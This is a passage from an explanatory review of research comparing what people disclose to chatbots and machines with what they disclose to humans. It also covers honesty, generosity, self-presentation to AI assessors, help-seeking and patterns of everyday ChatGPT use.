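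But people who have power over a speaker can often help them too. A doctor can record an embarrassing diagnosis and also prescribe treatment, so patients have reasons both to hide things and to reveal them. To separate the effects of power and usefulness, researchers would need to vary the human listener's power over the speaker while keeping the help on offer the same. None of the chatbot experiments described here did this.

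Some evidence suggests that whether people prefer to confide in an AI or a human depends on who the human is. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found that most people would rather share an emotional experience with an AI than with a human stranger. In a separate survey where the alternative was just "a human", more people preferred the human for personal matters. Shi and colleagues suggest that these respondents may have had friends or a therapist in mind. People may also overestimate how judgemental strangers will be. After a five-minute text conversation with a stranger, participants rated their human partners about one standard deviation less judgemental than they had expected.

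A chatbot might also get people to disclose more by disclosing things itself, because people often respond to a disclosure with one of their own. Kleinert and colleagues found that students whose partner's answers were more personal gave slightly more personal answers, but the partner's openness accounted for only about 3% of the variation.

That link came from students who believed they were exchanging confidences with another student. An assistant has no childhood or failed romance to reveal, so users may see such a confidence from it as a trick. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* reviews mixed evidence. One chatbot that disclosed things about itself encouraged users to share deeper thoughts and emotions over time, while another answered users' disclosures with deep ones of its own but failed to create intimacy. Reciprocity may explain why some chatbots are easier to confide in than others,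 but it gives machines no general advantage, since humans can reciprocate too.

Machines may also help only those who want to talk to one. Random assignment pairs some people with a chatbot or stranger they would rather avoid, but outside the laboratory people can often choose. Shi and colleagues asked participants which partner they wanted, then assigned one at random. Their analysis covered 944 people, who talked for five minutes with either another participant or a chatbot running GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.6.

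Participants who wanted the AI and got it rated the conversation as more empathetic, enjoyable and satisfying than people who talked to a human did. Those who wanted a human but got the AI were somewhat more satisfied than people who talked to a human, but didn't rate the conversation as more empathetic or enjoyable. The chatbot's replies to both groups scored equally on an automated rating of empathy, so the difference probably came from how people received them.

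Similarly, people who chose the AI expected a human to be more judgemental than the AI by 1.17 standard deviations, while people who chose the human expected no difference. An experiment that randomly assigns both groups to an AI or a human would average a large gain for some people with little or no gain for others. This could explain the near-zero average for disclosure, but it is a conjecture because Shi and colleagues measured how the conversations felt, not how much people revealed.

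In *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026), people who saw generative AI as clearly non-human and as similar to themselves in structure had about 11 times a baseline group's odds of disclosing something deep to it. The paper suggests that these people felt understood without feeling evaluated. It also acknowledges that confiding in an AI may instead have led people to see it as more like themselves.

Finally, a single conversation may be too short for a difference to appear. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* describes research in which people who talked to a robot ten times over five weeks disclosed more as the weeks passed. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people reported that their daily conversations with AI became deeper and more intimate over successive sessions, but the change was small (0.12 standard deviations). Neither result shows that machines have an advantage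 over time, because people also tell each other more as they get to know each other.

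## Why can a machine feel safer to talk to?

Croes and colleagues found that people can feel safer talking to a machine without telling it more secrets, so explaining the feeling only partly explains what people say. Researchers have attributed the feeling to less fear of being judged, the lack of consequences afterwards, and a belief that machines are secure. Others argue that people treat computers much as they treat each other, in which case talking to a machine should not feel much safer.

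### Fear of the listener's opinion

The psychologist Milton Rosenberg introduced the term "evaluation apprehension" in the 1960s as a warning to other experimenters. Earlier researchers had paid people to argue against their own opinions and found that smaller payments changed those opinions more. In *When dissonance fails* (1965), Rosenberg suspected that well-paid participants held to their original opinions to avoid looking bribed. When he made the payment and the opinion survey look like parts of two unrelated studies, larger payments changed opinions more. He took this as support for his idea but thought more direct tests were desirable.

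*Social Facilitation of Dominant Responses by the Presence of an Audience* (Cottrell, Sekerak and colleagues, 1968) reports the experiment with blindfolded onlookers. First, 45 students read nonsense words aloud, some only once and others up to 25 times. The researchers then flashed a reversed word on a screen for a hundredth of a second, too briefly for anyone to recognise it, and asked which word it was. The students could only guess, so their answers showed how far they fell back on the words they had practised most. A third of them guessed alone, a third in front of two students who had asked to watch, and a third beside two students wearing blindfolds, supposedly to get used to the dark for another experiment.

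All the groups favoured the words they had practised most, but people with spectators did so much more strongly. From lines fitted to the data, the researchers estimated that in each block of 30 guesses, people gave the most practised words about 12 more times than the least practised in front of spectators, 7 more beside the blindfolded students and 6 more alone. The difference between the last two figures could easily be due to chance. The blindfolded students could presumably hear every guess, but they couldn't tell how well anyone was doing because they couldn't see the screen.

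The experiment was small, with 15 students in each group. There is also some doubt about the cause, because the spectators had shown an interest in watching and the blindfolded students had not. Cottrell and colleagues acknowledged that they had not identified which feature of an audience matters. Even the students who sat alone had the experimenter listening to their answers over an intercom throughout, so the spectators evidently had an effect beyond that of a distant listener.

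Robert Zajonc proposed the rival view that company alone is enough to change behaviour. He also experimented on cockroaches, whose behaviour is presumably not affected by concern for reputation. But FORRT's *Social Facilitation*, a chapter of an open textbook, notes that a 2020 replication did not fully reproduce the cockroach result.

If machines feel safer because they reduce evaluation apprehension, they should feel less safe when someone who might judge can see or hear the conversation. *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026) describes a field experiment with a virtual robot teacher that fits this prediction. Keeping students' use of the robot confidential from their human teacher made them worry less about the teacher's judgement, and students who worried less used the robot more. The paper also describes a study of imagined hotel and restaurant encounters, in which speaking aloud to a machine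 made people worry more about being judged by others nearby than using a touchscreen did. Those who worried more were less willing to disclose information.

The relief should also be greatest for people who worry most about what others think. Two studies fit this prediction. In Kang and Gratch's 2010 study, socially anxious participants opened up to a virtual human. *Sleep disruption increases preference for artificial intelligence* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study that linked waking out of step with one's body clock to social anxiety and to a preference for evaluation by AI. However, people who prefer to be evaluated by an AI may not tell it more.

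### Gossip, retaliation and burden

A listener can do more than form an opinion. A colleague can repeat a confession, a manager can act on it, and a friend can lie awake worrying about it. A chatbot does not gossip with mutual friends, hold grudges or get tired of hearing about a divorce. (The company that runs it may keep a record, but that is a different risk.)

People may confide in a machine to avoid burdening someone, even when they don't fear that person's judgement. A widow who has often talked to her sister about her grief may be sure that her sister doesn't think less of her, and still not want to ring again at midnight. She might turn to a machine precisely because they are close and she wants to spare her sister.

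*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to AI during a mental-health crisis. About a third mentioned a fear of human judgement, and about a quarter did not want to burden anyone. Some had also been unable to get professional help, which is a reason to use a machine even if it feels no safer than a person.

Eom and Renner (2026), in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, interviewed 20 users of AI companions and heard similar accounts. One autistic user said that people judged them for oversharing and that sharing certain things with AI felt safer. Another spoke of "not burdening the people around us", and a third took recurring anxieties to the AI because they seemed too repetitive for friends. All the interviewees came from Reddit forums about AI companions, where people who have tried one and disliked it are probably scarce.

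Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a field study that did not recruit fans of AI companions. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, they asked 54 people, mostly students, to write a short reflection each day for four weeks and sent each of them one automated message in return about physical activity. Participants wrote about anxiety, overwork and in one case the death of a relative. One said they had shared things they "wouldn't want to bother like my friends about". The researchers conclude that participants shared more than they would have with humans because the system was not a person. That conclusion is based on nine interviews, with no human comparison, so it is better evidence of how people explain their openness than of how open they were.

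Fear of consequences can't fully explain the result of the virtual-human experiment at the University of Southern California, where people feared a hidden operator's judgement more than a program's. The operator was a stranger who had no obvious way to retaliate and would not have been troubled by what she heard. Experiments with strangers are therefore poor tests of this explanation.

### The belief that machines are secure

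People may also trust machines with information that isn't embarrassing. In a 2019 study by S. Shyam Sundar and Jinyoung Kim, 160 people making airline reservations were more likely to reveal their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one. A credit card number isn't shameful, so fear of judgement is an unlikely explanation.

Sundar and Kim attributed the difference to the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut that leads people to assume machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. For example, someone might worry that a clerk will copy down their card number, but assume that a machine will just follow its program. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs*, a short review of research on conversational programs, Cox (2025) notes that people who believed in the heuristic more strongly were more likely to disclose personal information to such a program.

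If disclosure depends on a quick assumption, it should change when people stop to think. A customer who has just read about a data breach may decide that a clerk is safer than a machine. The assumption also varies between people. Shi and colleagues found that people who chose to talk to an AI thought it would be more confidential than a human stranger, while those who chose the human thought the opposite. Expected judgement predicted people's choice better than expected confidentiality did. The machine heuristic may therefore have more effect on whether people share credit card numbers than on whether they confess something.

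### Social rules for computers

Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argued in 2000 that people apply social rules to computers without thinking, even though they know a computer is not a person. This view is known as "computers are social actors". If it is right, people should manage the impression they make on a machine much as they do with a person.

In one of the experiments behind this view, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave it better ratings when the same computer asked for them than when they answered on a different computer or on paper, just as people tend to be more polite about a colleague's work when speaking to that colleague. The computer seems to have caused socially desirable responding, which computers are supposed to reduce.

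People are expected to return a confidence with one of their own. In an experiment published in 2000, Moon tested whether this rule holds with a computer. The computer asked participants personal questions, but first gave some of them information about itself. For example, before asking about the participant's biggest disappointment in life, it said that it rarely got used to its full potential because most users didn't need its top speed. These participants gave more intimate answers than those who received only the questions. Cox cites several later studies in which people also disclosed more to a chatbot that disclosed things to them.

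Moon's result is striking because participants could hardly have thought that the computer had confided in them. But politeness towards machines may not fully explain it, because the computer's remark about its unused potential also showed participants what kind of answer to give, as an example on a form would. The experiment also does not compare machines with people, since no human asked the same questions.

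If people treat computers socially, they should disclose about as much to a machine as to a person. That fits the near-zero average difference Zhou and colleagues found better than it fits the popular claim that people disclose more to machines. It is harder to reconcile with evidence that people fear a machine's judgement less, since a machine that triggers every social rule should trigger that fear too. Perhaps some social rules are more automatic than others, so that someone can thank a chatbot out of habit without caring what it thinks of them.

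Much of the supporting evidence is also old. Eom and Renner point out that it concerns automatic reactions in brief, isolated encounters, whereas users of AI companions deliberately build a shared history over months or years. These users are choosing to treat the machine socially, perhaps because it lacks some of the drawbacks of a human listener.

### When embarrassment outweighs expertise

In *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing*, Vereckey describes three experiments on how people weigh the comfort of a machine against the skill of a human expert. Eric So of MIT and Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang of the University of Chicago reported the experiments in a 2026 paper. Participants generally considered human advisers more competent than AI ones on financial, technical, medical and career problems. Even when the researchers described the two as similarly competent,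 most people preferred the human and would pay more for one.

In one experiment, 965 people imagined having a problem such as a large credit card debt. Some read that the cause was outside their control, such as unavoidable medical bills, while others read that it was embarrassing, such as frivolous spending. They then chose whether to explain the problem to a human or an AI. Most chose the human when the cause was outside their control, but most chose the AI when it was embarrassing. The debt could be the same size in both cases, so the preference depended on what the debt implied about the person.

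Another experiment, with 744 people, varied how embarrassing the problem was and how competent the advisers seemed, using descriptions and ratings from independent experts. Participants were more inclined to choose the AI when it seemed more skilled, even if the problem was not embarrassing. They were also more inclined to choose it when the problem was embarrassing enough, such as being caught overstating their professional qualifications.

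Sussman and Yang describe a trade-off between competence and judgement. In *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, Zaino quotes their argument that the risk of being judged can keep people from disclosing the information that would make expert advice worth having. For example, a client who hides a gambling habit from a debt counsellor will get a budget that doesn't account for it.

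A simplified version of the trade-off shows when the choice flips. The formula and all the numbers here are invented for illustration:

human's advantage = competence lead − (embarrassment × judgement gap)

Suppose a client rates the human's competence at 8 out of 10 and the AI's at 6, which gives the human a lead of 2. The client expects the human to judge them at a severity of 5 and the AI at 1, a gap of 4. That gap is weighted by the client's embarrassment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The client chooses the human when the lead is larger than the weighted gap and the AI when it is smaller.

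| Invented case | Competence lead | Embarrassment × judgement gap | Human's advantage | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt from medical bills | 2 | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 | 1.6 | Human |
| Debt from frivolous spending | 2 | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 | −0.8 | AI |
| Frivolous spending, but a more reassuring human | 2 | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 | 0.6 | Human |
| Medical bills, but the AI's competence is 9 | −1 | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 | −1.4 | AI |

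With the original advisers, the client switches from the human to the AI when embarrassment passes 0.5, because 0.5 times the 4-point judgement gap equals the human's 2-point lead in competence. If the AI's competence rose from 6 to 7.5, the client would switch at 0.125, so even mild embarrassment would be enough. For a client who expected the AI to judge as harshly as the human, the judgement gap would be zero and embarrassment would never change the choice. The people in Shi and colleagues' study who preferred a human, and who expected no less judgement from an AI, resemble this client.

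The trade-off could also explain why people who imagined a consultation in Alsaad and colleagues' study would rather talk about hearing voices with a doctor in person than with a chatbot. However, an account with two adjustable quantities can fit almost any result after the fact. The experiment with 744 people is stronger evidence because the researchers varied both quantities instead of inferring them from people's choices.

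Both experiments used imagined problems, and Zhang and Zhu found that imagined and actual disclosure can differ. Someone who feels no real shame has to guess how much it would affect them. They could guess too low because they don't feel the dread of confessing, or too high because an imagined adviser can't show them kindness.

The third experiment avoided part of this problem by asking people to describe an embarrassing financial or technical problem of their own to a human or an AI adviser. The researchers paid people more for disclosing more, to encourage honesty. Two independent reviewers scored how directly each person admitted the cause, how much detail they gave and whether they tried to justify themselves. Vereckey reports that people justified themselves to the human 33% of the time and to the AI 15% of the time. By a common conversion, that is a medium difference of about 0.57 standard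 deviations.

This is some of the best evidence that people present themselves differently to a machine, because it comes from what they wrote rather than how they said they felt. A justification such as "everyone in my office was buying crypto" is clearly impression management, since the writer admits the loss while trying not to look bad. Someone who doesn't expect to be judged badly has less reason to add it.

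People can justify themselves less without revealing more. Two clients might admit to the same debt in the same detail, but only the one talking to a human might add an excuse. Another possible explanation is that people give each other reasons as an ordinary courtesy, and participants may have thought an AI would not care about theirs. Leaving out justifications could even make the advice worse. Someone who says they overspent because they were miserable after a divorce is making an excuse, but also telling a good adviser what to ask about next.

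### Machines that seem to be watching

People sometimes expect a chatbot to judge them. After talking to one for five minutes, participants in Shi and colleagues' experiments rated it about half a standard deviation less judgemental than they had expected. Expecting some judgement is understandable, since a chatbot can produce a disapproving sentence about someone's drinking whether or not it has an opinion.

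A machine may feel less safe to talk to when it seems more human. Cox describes a study by Matthew Pickard and Catherine Roster in which people were more likely to disclose shame to a voice without a body than to a virtual human or a human interviewer. In another study, people were more willing to disclose information to something called an "algorithm" than to a person or an "AI assistant". Both results fit an older finding by Sproull and colleagues that people presented themselves more favourably to a talking face than to text.

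A chatbot's memory may also affect how safe it feels to talk to. According to Cox, people may feel more judged by a chatbot that repeats exactly what they said in an earlier conversation, and perfect recall also raises privacy concerns. One user of a chatbot that kept no memory between sessions said that it felt like "just journaling with helpful prompts". But a participant in Hofer and colleagues' interviews disliked repeating themselves every day, and so wished the system had some memory.

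Hofer and colleagues suggest that designers who want people to be open about their health should present a system as a tool, not a friend. Moon's experiment seems to point the other way, since the computer got more intimate answers by behaving more like a person. Cox acknowledges that studies conflict on whether a stronger sense of someone being there helps or hinders disclosure. The effect may depend on which human quality the designer copies. People may respond in kind when a computer confides in them, but feel watched when it has a face. To test this, researchers would have to vary the two separately in one experiment.

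Vereckey reports So's warning that people gain little from a non-judgemental AI adviser if they worry that a human will eventually see what they told it. Someone who suspects that an employee reads the transcripts may write with that employee in mind and include the excuses they would give a person.

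## Do people reason and behave differently with a machine?

Someone who cares little about a machine's opinion might not only leave out their excuses but also share less money with it, lie to it for profit or ask it something they would be ashamed to ask a colleague. The meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues found almost no average difference in disclosure. It did find that people treat machines less kindly than they treat each other, but they trusted machines about as much as they trusted humans and made similar choices with both in economic games.

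### Generosity, guilt and trust

Behaviour differed most in voluntary actions meant to help someone else. Researchers often measure these with the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much to give a partner, who has no say. Other studies looked at how far people adapt to a partner's point of view in a joint task. Across nine studies, people were less helpful to machines than to people by 0.65 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.82), so about 74% of people with a human partner were more helpful than the average person with a machine. The results varied little from study to study.

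Zhou and colleagues also pooled eight studies of moral engagement, their term for moral acts, moral intentions and feelings such as guilt. It was 0.38 standard deviations (0.27 to 0.48) lower with machines than with people.

These figures don't necessarily show that machines make people behave worse. A program has no use for money, so a player who keeps it all may just understand the situation. The students in Kleinert and colleagues' experiment who wrote slightly less to a supposed AI may likewise have thought that it had no use for their extra effort. But people give machines some consideration. In a computer ball-tossing game, participants tried to compensate when other players excluded a machine, though less than they do for an excluded human.

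People's behaviour showed about as much trust in machines as in humans. Researchers measure this trust by whether people take a risk on a partner or rely on one when the outcome is uncertain. Across 18 studies, the average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.16 in favour of humans to 0.12 in favour of machines. When researchers asked people how trustworthy their partner was, machines scored 0.11 standard deviations lower, though it is unclear whether that small difference is real. People also rated machines as less competent by 0.46 standard deviations, even though the studies had matched the partners' performance. Apparently people can think less of a machine's abilities and still rely on it as much as they would on a person.

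The meta-analysis also covered strategic choices, meaning decisions in games where each player's winnings depend on what the others do. Across 13 studies, people's choices with machines differed from their choices with people by 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval that just included zero. The data were about four times as probable if there was no difference as if there was one.

### A guessing game against language models

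A simple guessing game shows how people reason when they try to predict a machine more clearly than an average over many games, which reveals little about it. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average of the three numbers wins.

A player who thinks the other two will choose at random should expect about 50 from each of them. A guess of 29 then matches the target, because the three numbers average 43 and two thirds of 43 is about 29. But the other two may have worked this out as well. If they both choose 29, the guess that matches the target drops to about 17, and each further step of this reasoning lowers it again.

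| Number expected from each opponent | Guess that lands on the target | Average of the three | Two thirds of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29 | 43 | 28.7 |
| 29 | 17 | 25 | 16.7 |
| 17 | 10 | 14.7 | 9.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reasoning ends at zero, where all three players tie and none can do better by changing only their own number. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium. But zero loses against opponents who choose 20 and 30, because the target is then about 11 and 20 is closer to it. A good guess therefore depends on how far a player expects the others to follow the reasoning.

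*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) had 72 students play a number-guessing game for a £3 prize, first against two other students and then against ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess was 29 against students and 23 against the language models. Half the students guessed lower against the models, by 18 points on average, while 38% guessed higher, by about 7 points. Three students guessed zero against other students, and 11 guessed zero against the models.

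Six of those 11 said the models would be able to reason their way to zero. Four others expected the models to cooperate so that all three players would tie and share the prize, though any number would have produced a tie if all three had chosen it. Both groups were wrong about the models. The researchers had used older ones, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, and both chose 50. Any guess below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50, so the students who chose zero would still have won.

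Practice may explain part of the difference, since everyone played against humans first. In three of the four sessions, students had played several versions of the game before the one the researchers compared. In those sessions the gap shrank from 6 points to 4, which chance could easily produce.

Even if the gap is real, the students who faced ChatGPT and Claude may have been adjusting to opponents they thought were clever, rather than to machines as such. Barak and Costa-Gomes cite an earlier experiment in which people guessed lower against graduate students than against undergraduates. On this account, people would play differently against a machine only if they thought it was better or worse at the game than a human, which could help explain why the average difference in strategic choices is so small.

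### Lying for money

If machines made people more honest in general, people should also cheat less when they report to one. Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, found the opposite. In 2013 and 2014 they asked 468 students in Zurich to flip a coin ten times, usually at home, and report the results. Each successful flip earned 2 Swiss francs, or about $2. Nobody could tell whether a particular student had lied, but the researchers could estimate how much a whole group had cheated, because honest reports should average 50% successes:

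cheating rate = 2 × share of flips reported as successful − 1

Suppose a group reports 62 successes in 100 flips. About 50 of the flips should have failed, and the group reported 12 of those failures as successes, so its cheating rate is 24%.

Students who reported to an experimenter had a cheating rate of 7.6% on a voice call and 11.8% in a text chat. The rate was 20.2% for those who reported to an automated voice system and 23.4% for those who used an online form. All four groups saw or heard the same wording, and the automated system played recordings of the experimenters' voices. The differences between voice and text could be due to chance, but those between human and machine were probably real.

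The extra cheating was also rather blatant. Honest students would report eight or more successes 5.5% of the time. Students reporting to a human did so 8.4% of the time, and those reporting to a machine 20.9%. Reports of six or seven successes, which arouse less suspicion, were about as common with humans as with machines. This suggests that students who spoke to a person were reluctant to look dishonest.

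The difference came from whether a person was there to receive the report, as in the surveys that used sealed envelopes. Anonymity can't explain it, since the experimenters knew every student's name. They also paid everyone, so the students could expect a human to find out what they had reported.

Some people seem to seek out this freedom. In a second experiment, 380 new participants reported one set of coin flips, then chose whether to report another by calling the experimenter or using the form. They split almost evenly, but people were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each additional success they had claimed in the first round. Outside the laboratory, people can often choose between a website and a phone line, so machines may attract less honest people as well as make people less honest.

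A machine's effect on people's honesty depends on what the machine can do. Maréchal and colleagues mention two earlier studies that found no significant difference in honesty between telephone and computer, though both studies changed the medium and the presence of a human at the same time. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites evidence that people cheat less beside a robot or an animated character that seems aware of what they are doing than they do alone. In the paper's own experiment, a human or machine auditor might catch and punish a lie. When participants knew how the auditor would check their reports, they cheated by similar amounts with either auditor. When the rules were vague, they cheated more with the machine, and tended either to be completely honest or to claim the maximum.

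### Presenting oneself to an AI assessor

People have more reason to care how a machine assesses them when the assessment helps decide whether they get a job. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, which reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) found that people in this situation emphasise their analytical side to an AI assessor and play down their intuition and emotions.

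In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a college and read that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. Those who expected an AI rated their approach as 0.44 standard deviations more analytical and 0.43 less intuitive than those who expected a person. Imagined applications are weak evidence of what real applicants do, so another experiment offered 1,789 people a chance to join a paid research pool. They ranked eight of their own qualities, four analytical and four intuitive, for either an algorithm or a person to assess. People again ranked the analytical qualities higher for the algorithm, but the effect was small.

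A further study added a group that described themselves without any assessor. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how analytical their approach was at 5.42 on average, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. If the people without an assessor described themselves accurately, expecting an AI led to more impression management than expecting a human. The researchers calculated that if an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would be accepted with an AI assessor but not with a human one.

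This seems to contradict the finding by So, Sussman and Yang that people justify themselves less to an AI adviser. But an adviser has no prize to award, and the person has already told it about the embarrassing problem. An assessor can reject an applicant, so the applicant has a reason to work out its criteria.

Applicants seem to present themselves as more analytical to an AI because they hold a stereotype about what it values. Participants expected an AI assessor to give more weight to analytical qualities than a human would, by 1.23 standard deviations. Goergen and colleagues then asked some people to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition as well. These people presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people with a human assessor did. The experiment is good evidence that the belief causes the behaviour, although the instruction was so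 direct that some participants may have taken it as a hint about what to emphasise.

Adding a human reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. When people learned that an AI would assess them first and a human would make the final decision, their answers fell between those for an AI alone and those for a human alone.

### Asking for help

In 1988 the psychologists Karabenick and Knapp published two studies of students who needed help. Moore, Sanders and Looby report in *Can We Chat Privately?* that in one study, the students who struggled most were less likely to seek help than those who struggled moderately. In the other, students chose between help from a person and automated help from a computer. Karabenick and Knapp concluded that the privacy of a computer can encourage students to seek help "when failure is likely", and suggested that it spared them embarrassment.

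Recent studies of AI in education fit this account, but most rely on students' own reports. Luik, Naruskov and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reported AI Usage for Learning in Computer Science Education*, surveyed 236 students on a database course in Estonia. Students who felt that asking for help threatened their self-esteem reported using AI more often and for more kinds of work. The link was modest. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on this feeling reported using AI about 0.22 standard deviations more often, after allowing for factors such as prior knowledge and hours of study.

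However, students who tended to avoid all help, for instance by skipping a question they couldn't answer, did not use AI noticeably more than others. An assistant may suit people who want help but dread asking for it, and still not reach those who have given up on help. The survey can't confirm this, because students who use AI a lot may come to find people more daunting.

In *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support*, Gray and Hobbs (2026) describe Beacon, a chatbot they built to answer programming students' questions from their course materials. In questionnaires and interviews, students described it as a useful place to go before approaching a lecturer. It is harder to tell from these opinions whether anxious students asked more questions as a result.

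People want to avoid more than embarrassment. One person interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) said that asking other people for help felt like owing them a favour, and another said that people grow impatient when someone repeats a question. But students surveyed for *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025) ranked AI behind online search and friends as a source of help, and high school students ranked friends and classmates highest.

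Using a machine can itself be embarrassing if other people can see it. In *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), a student described a seminar where ChatGPT was allowed but people were afraid to use it in case others looked down on them or thought they were cheating. They used it at home, where, the student said, "no one's watching them".

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports a field experiment on an online labour platform that randomly varied whether evaluators could see how much workers relied on AI. Concern about their image deterred workers from using the AI's recommendations, and their performance suffered. They feared that relying on AI would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement. Using the AI spared them from asking another person, but the evaluators could still judge them for it.

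Privacy worries can also offset the advantage. Moore and colleagues surveyed 532 university students about a library's live chat service. Students who were more anxious about looking for information were more inclined to use the chat, but they also worried more about their privacy, which made them less inclined to use it. Because a librarian answers the chat, the study is about communicating at a distance rather than with a machine. Anxious students may only need to avoid seeing the librarian's face.

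### Talking to a political opponent

Many people would rather not talk to supporters of the opposing party. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much less they mind talking to a chatbot that speaks for the other side. The researchers gave 608 American Democrats and Republicans a series of choices between talking about immigration with a political opponent for three minutes and spending a period of time thinking about their own death. The opponent was a person for some participants and a chatbot for others.

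If a participant chose the conversation, the next choice offered a longer period of thinking about death, and if they chose to think about death, it offered a shorter one. The choices closed in on the length of time at which the two tasks seemed equally bad. Participants then had to do whatever they had picked in the final round, so they had a reason to choose sincerely.

On average, participants found three minutes with a human opponent as bad as 9.65 minutes of contemplating death, compared with 5.06 minutes for the chatbot. The difference of 0.34 standard deviations is small to medium, and responses varied widely between people. Participants still disliked the chatbot. On average, they would spend more than three minutes thinking about death to avoid three minutes with it.

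Participants may have preferred the chatbot because they feared judgement, or because they expected it to be more polite or better informed. The experiment did not separate these explanations. Zhou and colleagues found a similar preference in other kinds of conflict. In six studies where the two sides opposed each other, people were 0.49 standard deviations more satisfied with machine partners than with human ones, but they were not more satisfied with machines when the two sides cooperated.

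In another of the five experiments, 500 people talked for ten minutes about the environment with a chatbot playing a typical member of the other party. Afterwards, they estimated that party's views more accurately, and their warmth towards its members had risen by about 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The chatbots exaggerated the views of the people they represented, but the Republican one was still closer to real Republicans than Democrats had expected Republicans to be. It was 0.61 standard deviations less environmentally minded than real Republicans, while Democrats had initially believed Republicans were 1.49 standard deviations less environmentally minded than they were.

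Talking to a political chatbot also probably made people slightly more willing to face a human opponent, though the effect could have been very small. After a five-minute chat, 1,069 participants chose between spending three minutes with a real opponent and spending three minutes thinking about death. About 67% of those who had talked to the political chatbot chose the opponent, compared with 61% of those who had discussed cats and dogs with an ordinary chatbot.

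In an experiment with 1,104 Democrats, those who had talked to a Republican chatbot felt 0.46 standard deviations warmer towards Republicans immediately afterwards than a comparison group did. A week later the difference was 0.05, too small to distinguish from chance.

### Can fewer social stakes explain both candour and cheating?

A person's social stakes are what they stand to gain or lose in someone else's opinion. Lower stakes could make people more truthful in some situations and less truthful in others. A soldier who admits to nightmares risks embarrassment, while a student who falsely claims nine successful coin flips risks suspicion. Both the admission and the lie become easier when there is no person to react.

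By the same reasoning, a machine could have opposite effects on how honestly people with identical symptoms report them. Someone claiming a disability payment would likely exaggerate more to a machine than to a person, while someone with nothing to gain and a reputation to protect would likely hide less. An experiment could test this by paying only some participants for reporting symptoms.

Students cheated about three times as much on a form as on a call, and the result held up when the researchers repeated the comparison a year later. It is much less certain that people are more candid with a machine than with a person. That may be because most disclosure experiments asked about fairly harmless topics, or the effect on disclosure may simply be weaker.

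Lower generosity probably has another cause. Cheating on the coin flips cost the researchers the same amount whether a student reported them to a person or a machine, so only the audience changed. A dictator game with a machine removes both the audience and the person who would have benefited from the money. A player could keep the money because nobody will think badly of them, or because nobody will be worse off. An experiment could separate these motives by having a machine handle the exchange while a human still receives the money.

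Social stakes explain even less well how people behave in the guessing game and with AI assessors. A student who chooses zero against Claude and an applicant who stresses logic to an algorithm both care about the outcome and are trying to predict what a machine will do. Their behaviour depends on what they believe about the machine, and a few sentences questioning that belief were enough to change how applicants behaved.

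## What do people confide to assistants and ask of them in everyday life?

Most of the experiments described so far gave people a topic, such as a treasured memory or an embarrassing debt. When people choose their own topics, they mostly ask assistants for information and practical help. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations on consumer accounts up to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. Practical guidance, information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of the conversations.

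Guidance, which includes tutoring and workout plans, made up about 29% of ChatGPT messages in one study, according to United Nations University's summary, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Information-seeking grew from 14% to 24%. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9%, and role-play 0.4%.

Messages outside those last figures can still be personal. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* also sorts messages by purpose, and counts 49% as asking, 40% as doing (such as drafting a letter) and 11% as expressing. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines expressing as sharing views or feelings without seeking information or action. "My father died and I can't sleep" would therefore count as expressing, while "My father died, so how do I get some sleep?" would probably count as asking, even though it reveals the same loss and trouble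 sleeping.

Personal use of ChatGPT has grown faster than work use. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% by mid-2025, and Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that work messages on consumer accounts kept declining until December. These figures leave out business accounts, so they overstate the personal share of all ChatGPT use. They may also miss some of the most sensitive messages, because OpenAI (2026) excludes people who say they are under 18 and people who opt out of letting it train on their chats. Those who opt out may have more to keep private.

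### Shares of conversations and shares of people

According to figures cited by Shi and colleagues, about 25% of people report using AI for emotional support, but only about 3% of conversations with general-purpose assistants are of this kind. These figures can both be true if the people who seek support do so in only a few of their conversations. Suppose 100 people each have 40 conversations a month, and 25 of them talk about their feelings in five of those conversations. A quarter of the people have then sought emotional support, but in only 125 of the 4,000 conversations, or about 3%.

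The share of people who use an assistant for something is the better guide to how widespread that use is, while the share of conversations shows what assistants are used for most. Neither shows how much a conversation mattered, since someone might ask for 30 recipes but ask only once whether to leave a marriage.

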